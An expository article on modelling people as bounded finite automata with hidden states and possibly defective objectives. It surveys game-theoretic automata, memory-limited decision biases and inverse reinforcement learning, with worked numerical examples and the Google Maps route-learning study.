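# Modelling humans as suboptimal automata with hidden states and defective objectives: uses and limits

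## What does it mean to model a person as an automaton with hidden states?

Modelling a person as a suboptimal automaton means treating their behaviour as if it came from a simple machine that is always in one of a small number of internal states, such as rested or tired, attentive or distracted. The person moves between these states as time passes and things happen, and how they act depends on their current state. An observer sees the actions but not the states. Some of the actions are mistakes, and the person may be pursuing a goal they would reject if they knew the facts and thought it over.

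This description combines ideas from three fields and doesn't name a single theory. Game theorists began modelling players as finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states, in the 1980s. Cognitive scientists study bounded rationality, the idea, which goes back to Herbert Simon in the 1950s, that people decide with limited time, memory and computing power. Computer scientists who work on inverse reinforcement learning try to infer what people want from what they do. A researcher can accept one of these ideas and reject another. For example, *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) models people as automata that make the best possible use of a few states, and it doesn't treat their goals as defective.

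### The automaton

A convenient definition comes from a paper about artificial agents, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*. They start from a very general idea of an agent: a rule that takes the whole history of what the agent has seen and done, and returns a probability for each possible next action. No real agent can carry its whole history around, so it has to keep a finite summary. That summary is the internal state. An automaton then has four parts:

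- M, a finite set of internal states, with m for any one of them;
- a starting state, m₀;
- an update rule, u, which takes the current internal state, the last action and the newest observation, and returns the next internal state;
- a policy, π, which gives the probability of each action in each internal state.

(Abel and colleagues use the letter S for internal states. M keeps them apart from the states of the world, for which S is the usual letter.)

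*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) predicts behaviour by writing it as short programs in the same four-part form. One of its illustrations is the routine of waiting for the green light and then going. A pedestrian following this routine can be modelled as an automaton with two internal states, "waiting" and "crossing", that starts in "waiting". The update rule switches the state to "crossing" when the pedestrian sees green. The policy is to stand still in the "waiting" state and walk in the "crossing" state. A driver can predict this person quite well without knowing where they are heading.

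The colour of the light is part of the world state, which is the condition of the environment, while "waiting" is part of the pedestrian's internal state. A person's internal state includes everything that affects their next action but can't be observed directly, such as fatigue, mood, attention, memory and belief.

In Abel and colleagues' definition, the update rule is deterministic, so the same state, action and observation always lead to the same next state. A model of a person usually needs some chance in it, because people don't become tired at predictable times, for example. *Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) represents a robot's human co-worker as a stochastic finite-state controller, an automaton in which the starting state is random and the update rule gives a probability of moving to each possible next state.

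### Worlds, rewards and planners

An automaton of this kind describes how a person behaves but not what they are trying to achieve. The four parts of the pedestrian model don't include the goal of crossing the road safely. Calling an action a mistake requires a task and a measure of success, and the standard tool for specifying both is the Markov decision process (MDP).

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a Markov decision process (MDP) as a set of world states, a set of actions, a table of probabilities for where each action leads, and a reward function. Its example is a robot finding its way around a large office building. When the robot tries to move one junction along the corridor, it sometimes stays put or overshoots. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the robot's next position depend only on where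 it is and what it does now, not on how it got there.

The reward function, R, assigns each outcome or action a number representing how much it is wanted. Choosing these numbers is easy in chess, as Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The right numbers for scrambling an egg are much less obvious. A reward function lets us rank policies. The best policy earns the most reward on average over the long run, with later rewards usually counting somewhat less than earlier ones.

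In an MDP the decision maker always knows the state of the world, but in a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, it gets only noisy signals of that state. The office robot may mistake a T-junction for an L-junction, and two corridors may look the same. It therefore has to act on a belief, meaning a probability for each place where it might be. Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four squares in a row and the goal on the third. The robot starts on one of the other three with equal probability and can tell only whether it has reached the goal. When it tries to move east, it does so nine times in ten and otherwise moves west, but it stays where it is if a wall blocks the move. If it moves east and does not see the goal, the probabilities for the first, second and fourth squares go from a third each to 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After another move east without seeing the goal, they are 0.10,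 0.16 and 0.74, so the robot is already fairly sure that it is on the fourth square, although it has observed only that it is not at the goal.

Beliefs like these are internal states. Two people in the same corridor with different beliefs about where they are will walk in different directions. An observer of a person is in much the same position as the robot, because the person's internal state is a part of the world that the observer can only guess at from signals. You et al. accordingly treat the human's current internal state as one of the hidden variables in their robot's POMDP.

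Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a pair, (p, R). The reward function, R, represents what the person wants, and the planner, p, is the process that turns R into a policy, which describes what the person does. The planner includes all of the person's rationality, biases and errors.

*Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) gives the example of a robot handing a mug to someone who must put it on a shelf and wants to avoid twisting their arm awkwardly. A far-sighted person picks a grip that will still be comfortable at the shelf. A greedy person picks the grip that is most comfortable right now, and then has to grasp the mug again before setting it down. Both people have the same reward function but behave differently because they plan differently. Another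 model of planning, very common in this literature, is Boltzmann rationality, which makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its value. Someone who plans this way makes many kinds of mistakes, but mistakes that lose a lot of value are rarer than those that lose little.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Optimality is an assumption about the planner. Other researchers have replaced it with different assumptions, but IRL always needs some assumption about the planner. For example, a commuter might drive home by the river every day although the motorway is faster. The conclusion that the commuter likes the river is sound only if the commuter knows about the motorway.

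Ng and Russell had already noticed that many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. This raises the question of identifiability, which is whether unlimited data would single out one value of the quantity being learned. A separate problem is misspecification, which occurs when none of the processes the model allows matches the one that produced the data. If the commuter takes the river road out of ignorance, and the model cannot represent ignorance, then the model is misspecified even if it fits the data well.

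### Three claims that can come apart

To describe a person as a suboptimal automaton with hidden states and a defective objective is to make three claims: part of what drives the person's behaviour is hidden, the behaviour falls short of the objective, and the objective itself may be defective. Each claim can be true when the others are false, though people tend to treat them as one.

A person's behaviour can depend on hidden states even if they make no mistakes. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the best policy nearly always picks a single action in each state, so someone who chooses optimally should act the same way whenever the state is the same. Yet actual choice data look random. Rawat and Rust explain that econometricians reconcile the two by assuming that the person sees things the observer does not. For example, someone who carries an umbrella on half of all dry mornings looks erratic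 to a neighbour, but may have read the forecast.

People can also make errors when nothing is hidden. In Dragan's handover, the mug, the shelf and the wish for comfort are all known, but the greedy grip still takes more effort than necessary.

Behaviour is suboptimal only relative to some standard, so the standard has to be named. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) considers people who are wrong about how their actions affect the world. Such a person's actions may be poor in the real world but close to the best available in the world as the person imagines it. The person chooses soundly given a hidden, mistaken belief, and that belief causes the loss. Similarly, the automata of Halpern and colleagues do worse than a reasoner with unlimited memory would, but about as well as anything with so few states can. Below, the standard is the person's own reward function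 in the world as it is, unless a source sets another.

A person's operative objective is the reward function that best explains what they do, under a given planner. Their endorsed objective is what they would stand by on informed reflection. The operative objective is defective when it differs from the endorsed one. King Midas, whom Dragan mentions as a warning about badly specified wishes, shows that this can happen without a hidden state or a mistake in execution. Everyone knew what Midas wanted, and he got exactly that, but he would have been better off if he had planned less well and failed to get it.

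### The fruit-and-crisps machine

An invented example is useful for keeping all this straight. Each evening a person takes one snack from a machine that always holds both fruit and crisps. On some evenings the person is rested and on others tired. Nobody else can see which. The following numbers describe the person completely:

| Tonight | Rested tomorrow | Tired tomorrow | Takes fruit tonight | Takes crisps tonight |
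|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Tired | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.85 |

M contains two states, rested and tired. The middle columns give the update rule, which is random and, to keep the arithmetic short, does not depend on what the person ate. The last two columns give the policy. The world state never changes.

Statisticians call this structure a hidden Markov model. *Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments* (2026), a tutorial, defines it by the probabilities of starting in each hidden state, of moving from each hidden state to the next, and of taking each action within each hidden state. Researchers use two-state versions on real people. *A hidden Markov model for unsupervised EEG-based tracking of auditory attention* (2026) models a listener as either attentive or inattentive, with brain recordings as the visible signal. *Joint modeling for learning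 decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (2025) models participants as switching between an "engaged" way of choosing and a "lapsed" one.

The snack example also has a real counterpart. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) asked people to choose between fruit and junk food to receive a week later. How hungry people were when they chose significantly affected what they picked, even though what mattered was how hungry they would be the following week.

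How often is the person in the example rested, in the long run? Call the share of rested evenings r. A rested evening follows a rested one with probability 0.8 and a tired one with probability 0.4, and in the long run the share has to reproduce itself from one evening to the next:

r = 0.8r + 0.4(1 − r)

This gives 0.6r = 0.4, so r = 2/3. In the long run, the person is rested on two evenings in three. The starting state soon stops mattering, because the chance of being rested approaches 2/3 either way. If the person is rested on the first evening, the chances of being rested on the next three are 0.8, 0.72 and 0.688. If the person is tired on the first evening, they are 0.4, 0.56 and 0.624.

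The overall rate of fruit follows directly:

(2/3 × 0.9) + (1/3 × 0.15) = 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.65

Over 300 evenings, we would expect the person to be rested on about 200 and take fruit on 180 of those, and to be tired on about 100 and take fruit on 15 of those. That makes 195 pieces of fruit and 105 bags of crisps. The average chance of taking fruit is therefore 0.65, but the chance on any particular evening is always either 0.9 (if rested) or 0.15 (if tired).

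The table does not include a reward function. Without changing any of its numbers, one could add a reward function that favours fruit and treat the crisps as noise or as a lapse that comes with tiredness, or one could suppose that a tired person simply wants crisps.

### Why anyone wants such a model

Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, report that engineers regularly ask them for the latest model of human behaviour, in a format ready to plug into a control system. Ho and Griffiths have to reply that no such model exists, but they can offer two kinds of model. A forward model predicts what a person will do from assumptions about their goals and beliefs. An inverse model infers those goals and beliefs from what the person did.

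The simplest use of such a model is prediction. Dragan notes that a self-driving car which treats other drivers as moving obstacles may never merge onto a highway, because it doesn't account for drivers slowing down when a car starts to pull in. Knowing the hidden state also improves predictions at the snack machine. Based on the average alone, the chance of fruit tomorrow is 0.65. If we know that the person is rested tonight, the chance is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.75, and if they are tired tonight, it is 0.45.

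A model of a person's weaknesses can also be used to help them. Dragan's robot holds the mug so that the most comfortable grip now is also a good one at the shelf, so the person's short-sightedness causes little trouble. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) simulates a human expert who warms up at first and then makes more errors as the workload grows, and it accounts for this fatigue when deciding whether the expert or an AI system should get the next case.

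Another purpose is to find out what people want, often because circumstances are about to change. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that used IRL on 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and that improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. They also describe a study of car taxes in Denmark, which had taxed new cars heavily for so long that its past data were little help in predicting the effects of a lower tax. Economists therefore used drivers' choices under the high tax to estimate what they want from a car, then simulated their behaviour under other taxes. Similarly, if the owner of the snack machine doubled the price of crisps, the table of probabilities would be of little use. A forecast would need some account of how much the person wants crisps and how that want leads to a choice.

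## What does the finite-automaton model explain about human behaviour?

The economists who began modelling people as finite automata took people's wants as given and changed the account of how a want leads to a choice. Standard game theory allows a player to use any strategy, however complicated. Simon's case for bounded rationality had had only a limited effect on economic theory. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, explained that this was because the procedures people use to reach decisions are hard to formalise and there is no single natural theory of them. He preferred analysing "somewhat artificial models" to waiting for a satisfactory description of human decision making. Robert Aumann had already suggested finite automata for this purpose in 1981.

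### Cooperation between limited players

The test case was the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Rubinstein's version, both get 2 if they both cooperate and 0 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets −1. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so in a single round two rational players both defect and get 0 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

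Players who meet repeatedly can base their cooperation on earlier moves, and quite small automata can do this. "Tit for tat", which copies the other player's last move, needs two states. So does "grim", which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for ever. A strategy that punishes a defection for three rounds and then forgives it needs four.

Rubinstein made the game infinite and assumed that each player cares first about the average payoff and, where payoffs are equal, prefers the automaton with fewer states, counting unused ones. Even this slight preference for simplicity rules out full cooperation. If both players use the grim strategy, neither ever defects, so each can drop the unused punishing state without lowering their own payoff. But once one player drops it, the other can defect safely. Rubinstein proved that the players must end up either defecting permanently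 or taking turns to exploit each other. If they alternate strictly, each gets 3 and −1 in turn, an average of 1, whereas steady cooperation would have given them 2. Rubinstein compared the lost threats to social institutions and human abilities that decay when people don't use them regularly.

Neyman (1985), in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, did not penalise computation but capped the number of states. The game has a fixed number of rounds, known to both players, and standard theory predicts that both will defect in every round. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both players defect in it. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. In experiments, however, people cooperate at least some of the time.

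A cap on the number of states can sustain cooperation. Suppose the game has 100 rounds, no automaton may have more than 99 states, and both players use the grim strategy. A player who defects before the last round gains 1 immediately and then loses at least 2 in every remaining round. The only profitable deviation is therefore to cooperate 99 times and defect in round 100, which requires 100 states. As long as the other player cooperates, the automaton receives the same observation every round, so once it returns to an earlier state, it repeats the same loop. With 99 states or fewer, its state in round 100 must be one it has been in before, and if it defects in that state, it has already defected in an earlier round. Neither player can do better than the grim strategy, so they cooperate to the end.

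Neyman's theorem covers much larger automata. *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* restates it for any whole number k and a long enough game of T rounds. If both caps lie between the k-th root of T and T to the power k, there is an equilibrium in which the players' average payoff is within 1/k of the cooperative one. With k = 3, the caps can be as large as the cube of the number of rounds, far more than a player needs to count to the last round. But once the caps grow exponentially with the number of rounds, the players can use every strategy in the original game and the usual equilibria return.

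According to Mor and Rosenschein, in *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, the usual way to make a cap on states restrain an automaton that can count to the last round is to "exhaust" it with a pattern of play so intricate that following it uses all of its states. They object that any noise would break the pattern. It is also hard to believe that people who cooperate are doing anything like this. Mor and Rosenschein get cooperation from a limit on time instead. In their model, each comparison takes one tick. The grim strategy needs one comparison per round, but a player who also checks whether the last round has come falls a tick behind, and the other player treats the delay as a defection.

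So whether limited computation predicts cooperation depends largely on the form of the limit. Ho simulated evolving automata in *Finite automata play repeated prisoner's dilemma with information processing costs* and found that a population that began by defecting often came to cooperate, but that this cooperation broke down when larger automata were penalised.

### First impressions and polarised beliefs

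Halpern and colleagues review the two approaches as applied to one person making a decision alone. In the first, the person chooses an algorithm, and the computation it does reduces their utility. In their example, someone wins $1,000 for correctly saying whether a number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, and gets $1 for passing. Many people would pass on all but the easy numbers. The answer is mathematically certain for every number, so a theory in which computation doesn't reduce utility cannot explain why anyone would pass.

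The same idea explains first-impression bias, the tendency to give early evidence more weight than later evidence. Suppose a person must guess which of two possibilities is true. Each signal is more likely than not to point to the right one, but takes a little effort to absorb. After enough signals, the expected benefit of another is smaller than the effort, so the person stops absorbing them. Later signals then have no influence, however many there are.

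Belief polarisation, in which people hear the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions, follows from the model if they start with different beliefs. In an invented example, two jurors, Ann and Bea, begin with no opinion, and each stops listening once she is 90 per cent sure. Each piece of evidence is right 70 per cent of the time. Before the trial, Ann hears one piece for innocence and Bea hears one for guilt. The trial then presents two pieces for innocence, followed by four for guilt. After the first two, Ann has heard three pieces for innocence and none for guilt, so she is 93 per cent sure of innocence and stops listening. Bea has heard two for innocence and one for guilt, so she keeps listening. By the end she has heard five for guilt and two for innocence, and is 93 per cent sure of guilt. If Ann had listened to everything, she would have leaned towards guilt too. Both jurors weighed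 what they heard correctly, and stopping was sensible if listening is tiring enough.

*Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (Wilson, 2014) derives similar biases from a cap on memory. In the model, the world is either good or bad and stays that way. The decision maker gets one signal about it per round and makes a single choice when the signals stop. Each round has a small chance of being the last. A decision maker with unlimited memory would count the signals of each kind, so their order wouldn't matter, but one with only N memory states can't keep a full count.

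The best N-state automaton, as Halpern and colleagues describe it, responds only to the strongest signal for "good" and the strongest signal for "bad". Its states form a line from 0 to N − 1, with 0 the most favourable to "good". Either signal moves it one step along the line with some probability, but the probability of leaving either end is very low. An automaton in state 0 has no record of how much evidence brought or kept it there, but it was usually a lot, so one contrary signal is probably noise and should rarely move it.

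Two automata that start in different states can make opposite choices after identical evidence. Suppose the world is bad, and two automata with five states each, numbered 0 to 4, start in states 1 and 2. The early signals happen to favour "good", and both automata move down one state, to 0 and 1. Later signals favour "bad". The automaton in state 0 stays there and chooses "good", while the other climbs to state 4 and chooses "bad". Wilson argues that the best use of a limited memory also accounts for confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

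### A world that changes

In Wilson's model, the world never changes and there is only one decision to make, whereas investors and commuters have to keep deciding as conditions change. Halpern and colleagues therefore let the world switch between good and bad with a small probability, π, in each round. The agent can play safe, which always pays 0, or take a risk, which pays a positive amount in a good world and a negative amount in a bad one. The agent doesn't see these payoffs, only a signal that is correlated with the state of the world. It gets that signal only after taking the risk, so it learns nothing when it plays safe.

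They couldn't find the best automaton for this problem, but they did find a simple family of automata that do well. The states run from 0 to N, and the automaton works as follows:

- In state 0 it plays safe. After each round it moves to state 1 with a fixed probability, which amounts to trying the risky option again.
- In every other state it takes the risk.
- A strongly good signal moves it up one state with some probability, unless it is already at the top.
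- A strongly bad signal moves it down one state with some probability.
- Any other signal leaves it where it is.

In one simulation, the world changes once in 1,000 rounds on average, and taking a risk yields 1 in a good world and −1 in a bad one. There are four signals, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in a good world and in the reverse order in a bad one. The automaton always moves up on the first signal and down on the fourth, and ignores the other two. An agent told the state of the world every round would average 0.5, because the world is good half the time. Always playing safe, always taking the risk and choosing at random all average 0. With the best rate of exploration, an automaton with five states averages more than 0.4, and one with two states more than 0.15.

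A short calculation shows that extra states make an automaton less likely to give up by mistake. In a good world, a two-state automaton has a 0.1 chance of receiving the fourth signal in any risky round, so it gives up by mistake about once in ten rounds. A five-state automaton that starts in the top state needs a run of bad luck to reach state 0, which takes about 1,100 rounds on average. When the world turns bad, it takes about 12 rounds to get from the top state to state 0, but this slower reaction does little harm in a world that changes so rarely.

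Halpern and colleagues also proved that as the number of states grows, the average payoff approaches that of the fully informed agent, provided π shrinks fast enough. Specifically, N times π must go to zero, because a longer line of states takes longer to descend, and π must also become negligible compared with the probability of exploring.

The human evidence comes from contests, described by Ido Erev, Eyal Ert and Alvin Roth, in which researchers competed to predict people's behaviour. People chose repeatedly between a safe move and a risky one whose payoff depended on what other players did. In the most successful model, BI-Saw, people have three modes. They sometimes explore by switching to the other option, but mostly they carry on as before. After a surprising signal, they may choose whatever looks best in a small sample of past observations. The automaton has a counterpart to each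 mode. It leaves state 0 at random, it stays in its current state after most signals, and that state serves as a rough memory of the last few informative ones. Halpern, Pass and Seeman, who first presented the automaton in *I'm Doing as Well as I Can* (2012), claim a match with the experiments "at a qualitative level". That description is fair, because they show that a nearly optimal strategy that takes little computation has the same ingredients as a model that predicts people well, which is a weaker result than predicting the choices themselves.

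### Slot machines and poachers

In *Bounded Rationality in Las Vegas*, Liu and Halpern (2020) studied the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown chances of winning. They proved that for almost any set of machines, no finite automaton is guaranteed to approach the average payoff of the best machine. If the automaton eventually settles on one machine for good, it may choose the wrong one because of an unlucky early run. If it never settles, it keeps playing worse machines at a rate that cannot fall to zero, because it has only finitely many states. Adding states can make the shortfall arbitrarily small.

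The preferred automaton models a gambler who follows Simon's idea of satisficing, accepting the first option that is good enough. The gambler starts with a high aspiration level and uses a counter to compare each slot machine with an imaginary one that wins at that rate. With 100 possible levels, the imaginary machine initially wins 99.5 per cent of the time. A win on the real machine then raises the counter with a probability of only 0.005, because the gambler expected to win, while a loss lowers it with a probability of 0.995. If the counter falls to −3, the gambler tries the next machine. If it reaches 20, the gambler plays that machine for ever. When every machine has failed, the aspiration level drops by one step and the testing starts again.

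The gambler shows several biases that psychologists would recognise. It starts out too optimistic, gives losses more weight than wins, and may stick with a "lucky" machine long after the evidence suggests it is a bad one. These biases all help the gambler make good use of its available states, and Liu and Halpern point out that they grow stronger when it has fewer states.

They compared four strategies in simulations with 50 slot machines. After 50,000 plays, the chosen machine's chance of winning fell short of the best one's by the following amounts:

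| Strategy | Average shortfall | States needed |
|---|---|---|
| Aspiration level | 0.008 | 115,000 |
| Elimination tournament | 0.007 | just over 100,000 |
| Epsilon-greedy | 0.025 | infinitely many |
| Thompson sampling | 0.003 | infinitely many |

The elimination tournament plays two machines alternately until one is clearly ahead, then matches the winner against the next. Epsilon-greedy plays the machine with the best record, except in a fixed share of tries, when it picks at random. Thompson sampling picks each machine with the probability that it is the best, given the results so far. Seventeen bits are enough to encode 115,000 states, so that number is less implausible for a human gambler than it sounds, though the study contains no human data.

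*Strategic Play By Resource-Bounded Agents in Security Games* (Liu and Halpern, 2023) examines a game in which a poacher and a ranger each choose one of several sites in every round. Both know how likely a rhino is to be at each site. The poacher wants to find a rhino without meeting the ranger.

Many people choosing between sites match probabilities. If a rhino is twice as likely to be at one site as at another, they go there about twice as often. They also tend to avoid a site where something bad has happened, giving a single striking event a lot of weight. In the simulations, automata with large memories learned to play the game's equilibrium strategy, while those with small memories moved towards probability matching. Liu and Halpern ran eight poacher strategies against four ranger strategies, with 1,000 rounds in each game and 100 repetitions. Against rangers who ignored the poacher's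 past moves, all eight did equally well. Against rangers who adapted, a limited memory could raise the poacher's payoff significantly, especially when the poacher also gave extra weight to being caught. A poacher with a long memory changes sites less readily, which helps a ranger who is learning the poacher's habits, so forgetting and overreacting make the poacher harder to catch.

Liu and Halpern recruited 94 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to play the poacher for 100 rounds against an automaton. Players earned $1 plus 10 cents a point. Liu and Halpern sorted them into three groups. The first visited all sites equally often or stayed at a single site. The second visited sites roughly in proportion to their rhino probabilities, and the automaton that best approximated this group had a memory size of 2 and gave extra weight to being caught.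 The third seemed to expect the ranger to match probabilities and chose sites accordingly. The automaton that best approximated this group had a memory size of 10 and gave no extra weight to being caught, so the overreaction that helped in the simulations doesn't appear in the model of the most strategic players.

### From matching behaviour to explaining it

These results suggest that a bias that looks like an error may be part of the best strategy available to someone with little memory, so the bias alone doesn't prove that the person is reasoning badly. The claim that people have these biases because they run such automata needs much more support than the studies provide.

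One difficulty is that different mechanisms produce the same bias. A juror who finds listening tiring overweights first impressions, and so does one who listens to everything but has only five memory states. Experiments could distinguish these mechanisms, for example by making evidence easier to absorb but no easier to remember. Halpern and colleagues suggest that the burden of computation could be tested experimentally. But no one has counted a person's memory states independently. The memory sizes of 2 and 10 in the poaching study are the values that best fitted the data.

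We also can't identify the human-like strategy by finding the optimal one under a limit on states. In the slot machine simulations, the elimination tournament did slightly better than the aspiration-level automaton with fewer states. Liu and Halpern set it aside because they doubted that a gambler would keep walking back and forth between two machines at opposite ends of a large room. Their reason is sensible, but it comes from what we already know about gamblers and casinos, not from the cap on states.

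These models also don't explain how people would acquire such good automata. Rubinstein explicitly left out the effort of working out which rule is best, and in the changing world even Halpern and colleagues couldn't find the best rule. Perhaps people acquire good rules by trial and error, or inherit them, but then the explanation depends on a learning process that the models don't describe.

The model's defenders mostly offer it as a way to explain behaviour rather than predict it. Rubinstein (2021), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, calls the automaton an abstract description of a player's mental process, not an actual machine. In Rubinstein's view, economic theory isn't meant to predict the future and can at most clarify concepts and offer "non-exclusive explanations". Liu and Halpern contrast their work with research that tries to predict what poachers will do. They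 aim to see how far computational limits can "explain and justify" behaviour that seems irrational.

Justifying behaviour requires knowing its objective, which the researcher supplies in all of these models. In the poaching experiment, some players stayed at one site or spread their visits evenly. Liu and Halpern suspected that many of them just wanted to finish quickly and collect the dollar, so they excluded the whole group when fitting automata. These players look like very limited automata if the objective is to score points, but they may have played perfectly if it is to collect the dollar quickly.

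## How does inverse reinforcement learning allow for human mistakes?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a person's objective from their behaviour, whereas the automaton studies took the objective as given. This is rarely simple, because people behave inconsistently. Over 300 evenings, the person at the snack machine takes fruit about 195 times and crisps about 105 times. A model in which people never make mistakes can explain this mixture only by giving both snacks exactly the same reward. Even one bag of crisps in 300 evenings would require equal rewards. IRL therefore needs a planner that sometimes picks the worse option.

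### Mistakes as random noise

The usual planner is Boltzmann rationality. It sets the probability of action a in state s to

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The sum covers every available action a′, so the probabilities add up to 1. Q(s, a) is the value of the action, which is its immediate reward plus the reward the person can expect afterwards. β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best action.

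With two options, the probabilities depend on the gap between the options' values. If β is 1 and fruit is worth 1 more than crisps, the person takes crisps on 27 per cent of evenings. If fruit is worth 3 more, they take crisps on 5 per cent. An observer can infer only β multiplied by the gap from these choices, so a careless person who loves fruit can look the same as a careful person who slightly prefers it. Researchers often set β to 1, which means that the values they infer are measured relative to the noise in the person's choices.

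To infer the gap, g, from the 300 choices, we look for the value that makes those choices most probable. If p is the probability of fruit for a given g, the logarithm of the probability of the data is

195 ln p + 105 ln(1 − p)

The slope of this expression with respect to g is 195 − 300p, the observed number of pieces of fruit minus the predicted number. If we start with g = 0, the model predicts 150 pieces, which is too few, so we raise g. The slope reaches zero when p = 0.65, which makes g equal to ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62.

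### From snacks to routes

The same calculation works for long sequences of actions, such as a drive across a city. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed it for records of real driving, which are noisy and imperfect. The method describes each route, ξ, by a list of features, φ(ξ), which might include its length in minutes and its number of U-turns. Each feature has a weight, and the reward for a route is the weighted sum of its features, w · φ(ξ). The probability of a route is then

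P(ξ) = exp(w · φ(ξ)) / Z(w)

where Z(w) adds up exp(w · φ) over every possible route. As with the snacks, the slope of the log-likelihood for each weight is the observed total of that feature minus the predicted total. If real drivers make fewer U-turns than the model predicts, the algorithm lowers the weight on U-turns, recalculates the predictions and compares again. It can't get stuck on a false peak, because the log-likelihood is concave, as *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes.

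*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains why matching these totals is a sensible aim. If the driver's true reward is a weighted sum of the features, any policy with the same average feature totals as the driver's earns the same average reward, whatever the true weights are. But many policies can match the totals. The maximum-entropy method picks the most random of them, so it adds no regularity that the features don't require. The exponential formula follows from that choice.

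Listing every route through a city is impossible, so the algorithm works backwards from the destination. It gives each state a "soft" value:

V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the average soft value of the states the action can lead to, with later values usually counting a little less. The soft value is similar to the value of the best action, but always higher when there is more than one option. For example, if two actions are worth 1 and 0, the soft value is 1.31.

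Economists had already reached the same formulas from a different starting point. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, the person always picks the best option, but each option has an extra value that only the person can see and that varies from one occasion to the next. If this hidden extra follows the extreme value distribution, a bell-like curve, the choice probabilities are exactly Boltzmann's, and economists call the result the multinomial logit model. The soft value of 1.31 also makes sense here, because the hidden extra sometimes makes the second option better, so having both available is worth more than 1.

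The same equation for choice probabilities can describe someone who makes mistakes or someone who makes none but has reasons the observer can't see. A good fit doesn't show which description is right. Taken literally, the maximum-entropy version implies that people value randomness in their own choices, and Rawat and Rust find it unclear why anyone would. They point to Matejka and McKay, who derive the same probabilities from the cost of acquiring information, though only for a single choice.

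### Choosing routes for Google Maps

Rawat and Rust know of no larger published real-world application of IRL than the one in Google Maps. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) treated each road segment as a state, giving about 200 million states. They trained the model on 110 million trips from a two-week period and tested it on 10 million others. The features included predicted travel time, distance, road surface and speed limit. Their largest reward model had 360 million parameters, including a separate adjustment for every segment, and training took the equivalent of 1.4 years on one graphics processor.

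They counted a recommended route as correct only if it matched the traveller's actual route exactly. The existing method, which chose the fastest route after adding hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads, matched 43 per cent of drives worldwide, and the new one matched just under 50 per cent. For mopeds and scooters, which they could test only in some cities, the figure rose from 45 to 56 per cent. They reported these gains as relative improvements of 16 and 24 per cent.

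The study also shows how much it helps to allow for mistakes. In nine test cities, a planner that always takes the best route matched 46.8 per cent of drives with the richest reward model. The maximum-entropy planner matched 50.1 per cent. The best planner, at 50.3 per cent, used noisy choice for the next ten segments and then assumed the best route for the rest of the trip. Barnes and colleagues suggest people may do something similar, considering all nearby options and approximating beyond that. The 0.2 percentage point improvement over the maximum-entropy planner is weak evidence for this, although the ten-step planner also trained 70 per cent faster.

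A case from Nottingham shows why the inferred reward isn't always something people want. The map data wrongly treated a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate is never closed. Drivers kept using the road, so the algorithm gave the gated segment a large positive reward. This corrected the recommendations, but drivers weren't choosing the road because they valued the gate. The reward function compensated for the map error because no other part of the model could.

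### Errors that noise cannot represent

Noise is a poor description of the person at the snack machine. The fitted gap of 0.62 suggests someone with a mild preference for fruit who often slips. On rested evenings, however, the person takes fruit with probability 0.9, a gap of ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. On tired evenings the probability is 0.15 and the gap is ln(0.15/0.85), or −1.73. The fitted gap matches neither of these, nor their average, which is 0.89 after weighting for how often the person is rested. Watching for another 30,000 evenings would only make the estimate of 0.62 more precise.

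Suppose the person wants fruit just as much when tired but grabs crisps out of weariness. No value of β can express this, because Boltzmann noise can lower the chance of choosing the better option towards one half but never below it, and the tired person takes fruit only 15 per cent of the time. Under this model, the only possible explanation is that a tired person wants crisps. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes letting β vary with the situation, but had not run the planned experiments on people. A variable β would allow the person to choose more erratically when tired, but still not to choose the worse option more than half the time.

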